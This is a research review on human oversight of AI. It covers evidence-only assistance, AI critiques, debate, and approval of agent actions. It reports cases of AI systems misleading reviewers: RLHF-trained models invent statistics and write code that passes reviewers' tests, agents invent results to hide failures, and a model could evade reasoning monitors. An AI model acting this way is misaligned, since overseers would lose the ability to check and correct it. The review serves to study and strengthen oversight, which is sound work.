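
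### Other tests of evidence without reasoning

An Australian experiment gives independent support for showing source text instead of an AI's reasons. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked people to check details that an AI had extracted from articles about threatened animals, such as the location of a study or its main finding. About 30% of the answers were wrong. Participants saw either the whole article, the three paragraphs that best matched the answer, or an AI's explanation of the answer. Those with the explanation caught fewer errors. Those with three paragraphs judged about as accurately as those with the whole article, but worked faster.

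The comparison was somewhat unfair to explanations, because the researchers had told the model to justify every answer, including the wrong ones. Everyone saw the AI's answer, so the study did not test giving people only the evidence. There were early signs that people relied on the AI too much when the answers were complex, and Irons and colleagues suggest that showing the full source may be better for those answers.

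Evidence can also be useful beside a verdict. In *Show me the evidence*, 208 crowd workers decided whether to use an AI's verdict on a claim or do more research. They rated the evidence as the most useful information, both when the AI was right and when it was wrong. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* adds that participants often used the evidence to identify persuasive but misleading explanations. In a pilot, the researchers had asked only whether each claim was true, and people often read the evidence and ignored the AI's verdict and reasons, so the researchers changed the question to make participants engage with the AI. A designer who wants independent judgements could instead ask only about the claim.

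A third experiment, in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, did remove the recommendation for some participants. The 290 participants judged whether a set of 16 words contained a given theme. Recommendations led people to require less evidence, but people who could explore the AI's evidence without a recommendation kept about the same standard as people without AI. Those who explored the evidence took 48.5 seconds per puzzle, compared with 28.9 for those who saw only a recommendation. The groups did not differ significantly in how well they distinguished sets that contained the theme from sets that didn't.

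### Harder tasks and newer models

Rishub Jain, who co-led the fact-checking study, led two follow-ups in 2026 with other teams. In both, the teams tried to combine people and AI on a wider range of tasks, but neither follow-up reproduced the first study's success.

In Xu and colleagues' study, letting people decide the cases where GPT-5-mini was unsure raised accuracy only from 68.9% to 69.3%, and the study was far too small to show that such a gain was real. On the questions where the model was least confident, people without help were right 28.4% of the time and the model 37.7%, whereas in the fact-checking study people did better than the AI on the cases it was unsure about. On deception-detection tasks, the model's confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones.

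Showing people the model's two most likely answers with short explanations raised their accuracy on the doubtful questions to 38.3%. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 points where the model was right and by 5.3 points where it was wrong, though the smaller gain could be due to chance.

In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items, including conversations in which an AI might be lying and possibly unsafe plans for an AI agent. The people's majority vote was right on 62.5% of items and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet on 65.3%, but the two often made different mistakes. Someone who always knew which of them to believe would have been right on 78.0%.

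The researchers tried two kinds of help. One showed three possible answers from Sonnet in random order, with reasons but no confidence figures. The other divided each task into smaller questions, many of which Google's Gemini had already answered.

| Help | People right when the AI was wrong, without help | People right when the AI was wrong, with help |
|---|---|---|
| Three possible answers from Sonnet | 36.7% | 20.6% |
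| Smaller questions, partly answered by Gemini | 36.2% | 21.8% |

Overall accuracy barely changed, because people with help did better when the AI was right. But the help removed more than a third of the corrections people would have made on their own. On detailed unsafe plans, people's accuracy fell from 89.7% to 81.2% with the three answers and to 84.9% with the smaller questions. Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons don't prove the help caused the changes.

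Dividing the items between people and AI didn't improve accuracy either. Even when the researchers picked the best rule for each of 260 combinations after seeing the results, average accuracy was 0.3 points below that of whichever of the two was more accurate. Vaccaro and colleagues found in a 2026 meta-analysis that dividing the work was associated with better results, so some divisions probably help. But it is difficult to know in advance which cases to give to people.

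Shi and colleagues call evidence-only assistance a promising starting point, but neither follow-up tested it. The evidence that it works with a more accurate AI therefore still comes from the original study, where the benefit disappeared with practice.

### What would have to hold for a stronger system

The fact-checking study had several conditions in its favour that a stronger system may not meet.

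| Condition | In the fact-checking study | With a stronger system |
|---|---|---|
| People do better than the AI on some cases | They did on the 280 doubtful sentences | The AI may do better even where it is unsure |
| The AI's confidence identifies those cases | It matched the AI's accuracy fairly well | More of the remaining errors may be confident ones |
| Overseers can judge the evidence | One sentence and a few quotations | A large program or a long research report |
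| The evidence is genuine and fairly selected | Software checked the quotations, and the AI was not trying to mislead | A system could select real quotations that support a wrong answer |
| Someone can establish who was right | Trained raters supplied an answer key | Experts may be unable to tell |

The first two conditions are likely to fail first, because they already failed in Xu and colleagues' study. Agarwal and colleagues' projection for a 2026 model also supports this, since giving the model's doubtful statements to people would add only 0.3 points. Better overseers could delay this. All the raters in Jain's three studies were crowd workers, and Vaccaro and colleagues found that crowd workers gained less from AI help than other participants did. An organisation can also use the method in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025)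 to estimate how much useful information its experts have that an AI lacks, even if they don't use it well.

The third condition depends more on the task than on the AI's accuracy. A crowd worker can compare a sentence about strawberries with a quotation about vitamin C, but a program has no equivalent passage to look up, so the overseer has to work out which test would expose a fault. The 36 people overseeing a coding agent, mentioned earlier, went wrong at this step, and *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reports that they sometimes misread the evidence they had. Evidence-only assistance might still help if the AI supplied the right test, but the overseer would then be relying on the AI to identify where its own work could fail.

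It is harder to predict when the fourth condition would fail, because that depends on how developers train a system as well as on how capable it is. Suppose ten web pages discuss a false claim, and three of them support it. An assistant that shows a fair selection will probably include a page that contradicts the claim. But if it shows only the three supporting pages, the overseer sees a screen that looks just like one for a true claim. Checking the quotations would reveal nothing wrong, because they are all genuine. To catch the error, the overseer would have to search independently or have a second system look for opposing evidence, an idea related to AI debate.

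Even an honest assistant could mislead people if its search turned up poor evidence. Jain and colleagues' results could hide this harm, because they sorted cases by whether the AI's final verdict was right, not by whether its evidence was sound. When the verdict was wrong, the AI may often have found good evidence and drawn the wrong conclusion from it, in which case hiding the conclusion would be enough. Suppose that happened in half of the wrong verdicts, and seeing the evidence raised raters' accuracy by 15 points in those cases, while poor evidence lowered it by 10 points in the other half. The average would be a gain of 2.5 points, the same as the study found. If a stronger system rarely reasons badly from good evidence, more of its remaining errors may come from poor evidence, and evidence-only assistance would pass that evidence on to the overseer.

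The last condition matters because nobody can test the others without knowing the right answers. Jain and colleagues expect reliable answers to become harder to collect as AI improves. There is also little practical experience to learn from. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI lab putting methods for supervising more capable systems into production. As long as experts can still establish the right answers, researchers could measure whether evidence-only assistance helps practised overseers catch an AI's confident errors. The final wave of the fact-checking study covered all 1,918 sentences, including those the AI got confidently wrong, but the doubtful sentences are the only ones for which the paper separates raters' results by whether the AI was right.

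## Using AI critiques and debates to expose errors

An overseer who is given quotations from sources must still work out what is wrong with an answer. Few people could do that unaided for a long program or a technical argument. Researchers have therefore tested two formats in which an AI looks for the fault. A critique points to a specific passage in an output and explains what is wrong with it. In a debate, two AIs argue for opposing answers before a human judge.

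AI developers want critiques and debates because they expect to supervise systems that outperform their overseers. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, which sets out Google DeepMind's approach, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) expect supervision to get harder as the gap in ability widens. For sufficiently powerful systems, they therefore plan to use AI in oversight instead of relying on people alone.

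### How a critique works

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) gives an example from CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI trained to criticise code. A user had asked for a program that opens files only if they are inside a folder called "/safedir". The program checked whether the file's path started with "/safedir". CriticGPT quoted the line containing this check and commented that an attacker could get past it by giving another folder a similar name. A reviewer without security experience might never think of this attack, but can confirm that it works in a minute by trying a folder called "/safedir2".

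The procedure has four steps:

1. The critic receives the task and the finished output.
2. It quotes the passages that look faulty and comments on each.
3. The overseer checks the comments and dismisses the mistaken ones.
4. The overseer accepts, corrects or rejects the output.

All this assumes that a fault is easier to confirm than to find. That is plausible for the folder check, but less so for a fault with no single location, such as a misleading overall impression in a summary. McAleese and colleagues point out that real bugs can be spread over many lines and be hard to explain.

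Overseers also have to recognise when a reported fault is not real. Suppose a critic reports a serious fault in 80% of wrong outputs and 15% of correct ones. Overseers confirm nine in ten of the true reports, dismiss nine in ten of the false ones, and accept every output without a report. If the AI gets 100 of 1,000 yes-or-no cases wrong, overseers catch 72 errors and override about 14 correct outputs, which leaves about 42 errors. If the AI gets only 20 wrong, they catch about 14 errors and override about 15 correct outputs, which leaves about 20 errors, no better than the AI alone.

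### Real faults and invented ones

In an early test with people, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI asked participants to list the faults in short summaries of stories and articles (*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, 2022). Some participants worked alone, while others saw up to eight critiques from a language model, which they could adopt, edit or ignore. Those who saw critiques listed about 50% more faults in roughly the same time.

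To check whether people simply accepted whatever the model suggested, the researchers had writers put a deliberate, hard-to-spot flaw in some summaries and later judge which criticisms were valid.

| | Without critiques | With critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Found the planted flaw | 27% | 45% |
| Valid criticisms per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Invalid criticisms per summary (calculated from the share judged valid) | 0.23 | 0.39 |

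The share of valid criticisms hardly changed (73% without help and 71% with it), so people didn't just lower their standards. But they still missed most of the planted flaws, and they made more mistaken criticisms as well as more valid ones. Their task was to find faults, not to decide whether to accept each summary, so the experiment doesn't show how many good summaries they would have rejected.

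McAleese and colleagues applied the idea to realistic programming work with CriticGPT. They paid contractors to hide subtle bugs in ChatGPT's code and describe each one as if they had found it in a review. Contractors then rated critiques of the altered code, with the planted bugs as known faults to look for, and the researchers trained CriticGPT to write critiques that would score well.

Both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT caught substantially more of the planted bugs than human reviewers did. The reviewers had a median of five years of Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each program. For bugs that ChatGPT had made itself, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time.

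However, the models invented problems and complained about trivial ones much more often than people did. The researchers could adjust how often this happened by generating many critiques of each program and choosing among them with a larger or smaller bonus for length. Longer critiques caught more real bugs but also contained more false ones. McAleese and colleagues say they don't know which balance is best. Reviewers who started from CriticGPT's comments and deleted or edited them wrote more complete critiques than reviewers working alone, and invented fewer problems than CriticGPT alone. That supports keeping a person in step 3, though again the researchers rated the written critiques, not decisions to accept or reject code.

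In one test, CriticGPT reviewed ChatGPT answers that a contractor had rated "flawless". Where it reported a problem, a second contractor read the critique and found a substantial fault in 24% of cases. When contractors rated "flawless" answers again without critiques, they found comparable faults in 6%. But the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged, while the 6% has no such selection, so CriticGPT may have been good at choosing which answers to recheck without making reviewers any better at judging them. In the other 76% of flagged cases, the critique led to no substantial change, so the time spent on it may have been wasted.

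If an AI critic reports no flaws, that is only weak evidence that an output is sound. Saunders and colleagues compared how well models could tell that an answer was flawed with how well they could state the flaw. They found no clear sign that the ability to state flaws was catching up with the ability to detect them as models got larger, which suggests that models may detect flaws they don't put into words.

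### How a debate works

Geoffrey Irving and two colleagues proposed debate as a safety method in 2018. A typical experiment assigns one AI to each of two answers. Each AI writes an argument for its answer, reads the other's, and replies over a fixed number of rounds. A judge then reads the transcript and chooses an answer. Each debater can point out the other's mistakes, including ones the judge would have missed.

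For debate to work, it must also be harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie. If the AI defending the wrong answer argues just as well as its opponent, the judge learns nothing from which one sounds better.

Experiments usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI or person argues for one answer and the judge can ask questions. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that everyday chatbot use has this structure. But in most experiments, researchers assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always agrees is right on only 50% of questions. In practice, an overseer who always agreed with an AI that is right 90% of the time would also be right 90% of the time. Debate can therefore beat consultancy in an experiment and still be less accurate than always agreeing with the AI would be in practice.

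### Why hidden information mattered

The first experiments were discouraging. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), people who knew a long text wrote one argument for the right answer to a question and one for a wrong answer. Readers who had not seen the whole text did no better with the arguments than without them. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), by the same group, added a round of counter-arguments, which didn't help either.

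Debate did better when the debaters had a text that the judge could not read. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) found in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that judges in this setup were more accurate after a debate than after a consultancy. More skilled debaters made judges more accurate in debates and less accurate in consultancies. Many of the judges' errors in consultancies occurred because consultants obscured relevant evidence that an opponent could have brought up.

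*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) replaced the human debaters with language models and found similar results. Debates between stronger models helped weaker judges, and making the debaters more persuasive helped further. When judges heard from a single consultant instead, they agreed with stronger consultants more often but were less accurate.

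These results are hard to interpret because the judges couldn't read the text. Every true detail a debater reveals is new information to such a judge, and an opponent can supply whatever the other side leaves out. Some of the benefit may come from this extra information instead of the quality of the arguments. Later work with AI judges fits that explanation. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) summarizes this work and reports that debate has not consistently beaten direct answers from judges who have the same information as the debaters.

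Whether the experiments apply to a real oversight problem then depends on what the overseer lacks. A manager who hasn't read a 300-page contract is in much the same position as the judge without the story, because a debater can quote the clause that matters. Someone who has a full mathematical proof but can't follow it needs more help than quotations can give.

### Recent trials with human judges

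Two newer trials did not use the hidden text. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave 192 people difficult questions about law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants answered, talked to an early OpenAI chat model, and could then change their answer. Half of them first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. Each person received four questions, and the model had answered exactly three of them correctly when the researchers asked it directly. Participants knew that the model was usually but not always right.

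People finished with 71% of answers right, below the model's 75%. Those who had read both arguments scored 73% and the others 69%, a difference that could be due to chance. Reading both arguments made people more accurate when the model was wrong, though the researchers had not planned that comparison. It also made people move less towards the model's answer overall, and they did not resist wrong answers significantly more than right ones. The arguments may therefore have mostly made people more willing to override the model, whether it was right or wrong.

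Conversation with the model exposed some errors. People reached the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases where the model's direct answer was wrong. In 40 of these, they got the model to contradict itself or pieced together the answer by asking several questions. In another 20, the model gave the right answer during the conversation.

In their second study, Recchia and colleagues let participants check the model's answers online and gave some participants AI-written research guidance. The guidance did not help overall, and both groups became more confident in the model's answers after their research, even when those answers were wrong.

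Carro and colleagues ran a fuller version of debate. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of questions about little-known topics in science and technology, such as 1970s US policy on supersonic aircraft. Each side had three turns of at most 100 words. About half of the 507 non-expert participants started with a false belief about the general topic.

| Format | Right before | Right after |
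|---|---|---|
| Debate, individual judges | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Consultancy, individual judges | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate, majority vote of a group | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Debate, vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The improvement with debate was statistically significant (p = 0.028), which makes this the most encouraging recent result with people, though still a modest one. The study appears to have had only about 92 individual judges, so the margin of error around 57.6% includes 50%, the score expected from guessing between two answers. The debate group also started below chance, so anything that merely weakened its false beliefs would have raised its score, while the consultancy group had no such room to improve. A simple comparison of the two final scores gives p ≈ 0.25.

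Voting seems worth the effort where an organisation can use several judges. The judges can vote separately, because discussion after the debate added nothing. Their confidence was also informative, as the most confident 28% of judgements were right 75% of the time, compared with 61% for all judgements in that analysis.

Several AI models weaker than the debaters did far better on these questions before reading any debate. Claude Sonnet 4 answered about 85% correctly and Gemini 3 Flash about 93%. An organisation that trusted those models could have asked them instead. Debate is for questions that no trusted model can answer, and this trial could only imitate that situation by choosing people who didn't know the answers.

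The weaker models were also unreliable judges of debates. GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, but Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, fell from 72% to 48%. Replacing human judges with cheaper AI judges could therefore make a debate harmful.

### Outputs tuned to convince

The main threat to both formats is that a system may learn to produce whatever people approve of. Many developers train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate outputs, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and training rewards outputs with high predicted ratings. Training can therefore reward mistakes that raters miss.

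In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested this with two small models, one that answered questions about a long passage and one that wrote programs. Reviewers had three minutes to check an answer, with the passage in front of them, or ten minutes to check a program, which they could run. The table shows how often they approved wrong outputs.

| Task and source of the reward | Before training | After training |
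|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings of arguments about similar passages | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general preferences of chatbot users | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, the two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training barely improved the models' accuracy. The question-answering model learned to invent statistics, select favourable quotations and argue consistently for wrong answers. The programming model wrote tangled programs that passed the few simple tests reviewers tended to try. One wrong program passed every test its reviewer wrote but only 26.8% of the official ones. Reviewers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so carelessness doesn't explain the result.

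*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) later re-examined the training and found that the software had cut the passages so short that 86–88% of the questions could not be answered from what remained. The model that supplied the reward never saw the passages. With full passages and a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, and the misleading pattern disappeared.

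The re-examination retrained the model in only one of the three settings and didn't repeat the tests with people. It also changed the model, and the pattern did not return even with the passages cut short again, so the missing text can't fully explain it. The re-examination does accept that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead.

Wen and colleagues replied that limited information is realistic, because human raters can't check long documents either. That defence is weak for the cut passages, since a developer would normally want the model to see the question's source. It is stronger for the reward, because a rater who can't check an answer can reward only how convincing it looks, and people who oversee a stronger system may often be in that position. The original percentages are therefore a poor guide to ordinary training, but the experiment shows what can happen when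 the reward doesn't depend on whether the answer is correct.

An AI doesn't need such training to be persuasive. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI systems with professional canvassers, world-championship debaters and the winners of a persuasion tournament. Across 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, AI was reliably more persuasive than the experts, even when they had prepared and could win £1,000 bonuses. The advantage seems to come from producing more information faster. After coaching, the experts could match an AI that was limited to human writing speed and length.

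The experiment measured how opinions changed, not whether people accepted wrong outputs. For oversight, it matters more whether true claims are easier to argue for than false ones. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports that AI arguments for false claims were as persuasive as those for true claims when listeners had little confidence in their own view, and less persuasive only when listeners were already confident of the truth. Arguing for the truth also helped AI persuaders less than it helped human ones. If this holds for debates, they will help judges least on the subjects the judges know least about.

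A system might also escape notice without persuading anyone. OpenAI reports in its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra that models of this class could evade the automated monitors that read their written reasoning. The evidence comes largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring. Overall, OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra less likely than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions.

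Critiques work poorly on faults that leave no trace in the output. If an AI reports that an approach didn't work, the fault may be that it never ran a particular experiment, and a critic that sees only the report has no faulty passage to quote.

### Defences against convincing errors

Verifiable quotations are the simplest defence. The automatic quotation check in the fact-checking study would have exposed an invented passage like those in Wen and colleagues' experiment, but not a real quotation taken out of context.

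An opposing critic could supply the missing context, since its task is to look for evidence for the other side. There is little direct evidence that this works when both sides write fluently. In the fact-checking study, two full AI outputs arguing for opposite verdicts had no significant effect on accuracy. Limiting both sides to a few sentences, as Carro and colleagues did, might reduce the advantage of volume that Hackenburg's team found, but would also leave less room for real evidence.

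*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* describes the conditions under which repeated checks offer another defence. Let s be the highest chance that a properly performed check passes a false claim, and e the highest chance that the person performs the check wrongly. A false claim then survives one round with a probability of at most s + e. If s is 10% and e is 20%, this limit is 30%, and three independent rounds reduce it to 0.3³, or about 3%. But if the person misunderstands the subject, they may repeat the same mistake in every round, and the chance of survival could stay close to 20%. Using different people or different kinds of check would make the rounds more independent.

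Developers could also use debate in training, rewarding a model for winning against an opponent instead of for pleasing a rater directly. Carro and colleagues cite recent work in which models trained this way exploited flawed rewards less, and other work in which the debaters learned to exploit the judge. The gap in ability between the overseer and the system also matters. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes a study of oversight in four games. Debate was the most successful method tested, but every method succeeded less often as the system under oversight became stronger.

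### Approval requests and summaries from agents

Most of these experiments give the judge one answer at a time. An AI agent may instead work for hours, editing files, running programs and using other services. Its overseer usually sees requests for approval along the way and a summary at the end. The agent's full record, including any displayed reasoning, is often too long to read.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that this arrangement wears overseers down. People who receive one request after another stop paying attention to what they approve. They must also judge each step like an expert while remembering the overall plan, and they usually want the task finished. Experienced developers take shortcuts, such as trusting that an agent will follow its plan or that code is correct if it passes its tests.

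The checking inequality from earlier shows why approving everything can be reasonable. Suppose one request in 200 is harmful, a check finds 60% of the harmful ones, and each check costs 3. Checking is then worthwhile only if a harmful action causes a loss of more than 1,000, since 0.005 × 0.6 × 1,000 = 3. A request to delete a customer database is therefore worth checking carefully, but reading every request to edit a draft would waste time.

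*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends setting approval requirements according to how risky and reversible each action is, and relaxing them for agents that prove reliable. But an agent's record on routine actions may be weak evidence of whether it will take rare, harmful ones, so designers should be slow to relax the approvals that guard against those.

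Summaries have a different weakness. An overseer can't notice a problem that the summary leaves out. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents hid failures by inventing results or files. They also warn of a possible feedback loop. If developers count approvals as successes and train on them, tired overseers will reward summaries that are confident and easy to skim, which make careful review less likely. Wen and colleagues' experiment makes this loop plausible, but Mitchell and colleagues have not measured it in agents.

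Some researchers are trying to direct overseers to the decisions that most need checking. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) introduces test cases from software projects for this purpose. Some involve a requirement the agent omitted, and others a subtle change to what the program does. A tool that found these omissions and changes would give overseers something close to a critique, with evidence attached. Overseers would still have to confirm each problem, so a high score for the tool would not by itself show that they catch more errors.

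Mitchell and colleagues' own proposals vary in how much evidence supports them.

| Proposal | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Overseers record their own view before seeing the agent's | Mixed results in experiments on single decisions |
| The agent finishes a unit of work, then shows all the changes together | Argued from the need to judge related actions in context |
| Software compares the agent's summary with its raw record | Agents do misreport their work, but the benefit to overseers is only argued |
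| Organisations plant known errors in the agent's work | Shows whether people catch errors, but the benefit of acting on the results is only argued |
| Overseers take breaks, rotate and practise without AI | Argued from research on fatigue and loss of skill |

Of these measures, planted errors are the most useful to start with because they could also show whether the others work. Mitchell and colleagues caution that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers may use the results to judge staff. Overseers might then learn to look for planted errors instead of real ones.

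The paper's central claim, that overseeing agents erodes the skills the job requires, has also not yet been tested directly. Much of the supporting evidence comes from other work with automation and AI, such as essay writing, and from developers' own accounts of losing touch with their code. A direct test would follow the same overseers for months and measure whether they come to catch fewer planted errors than colleagues who regularly do the work themselves.
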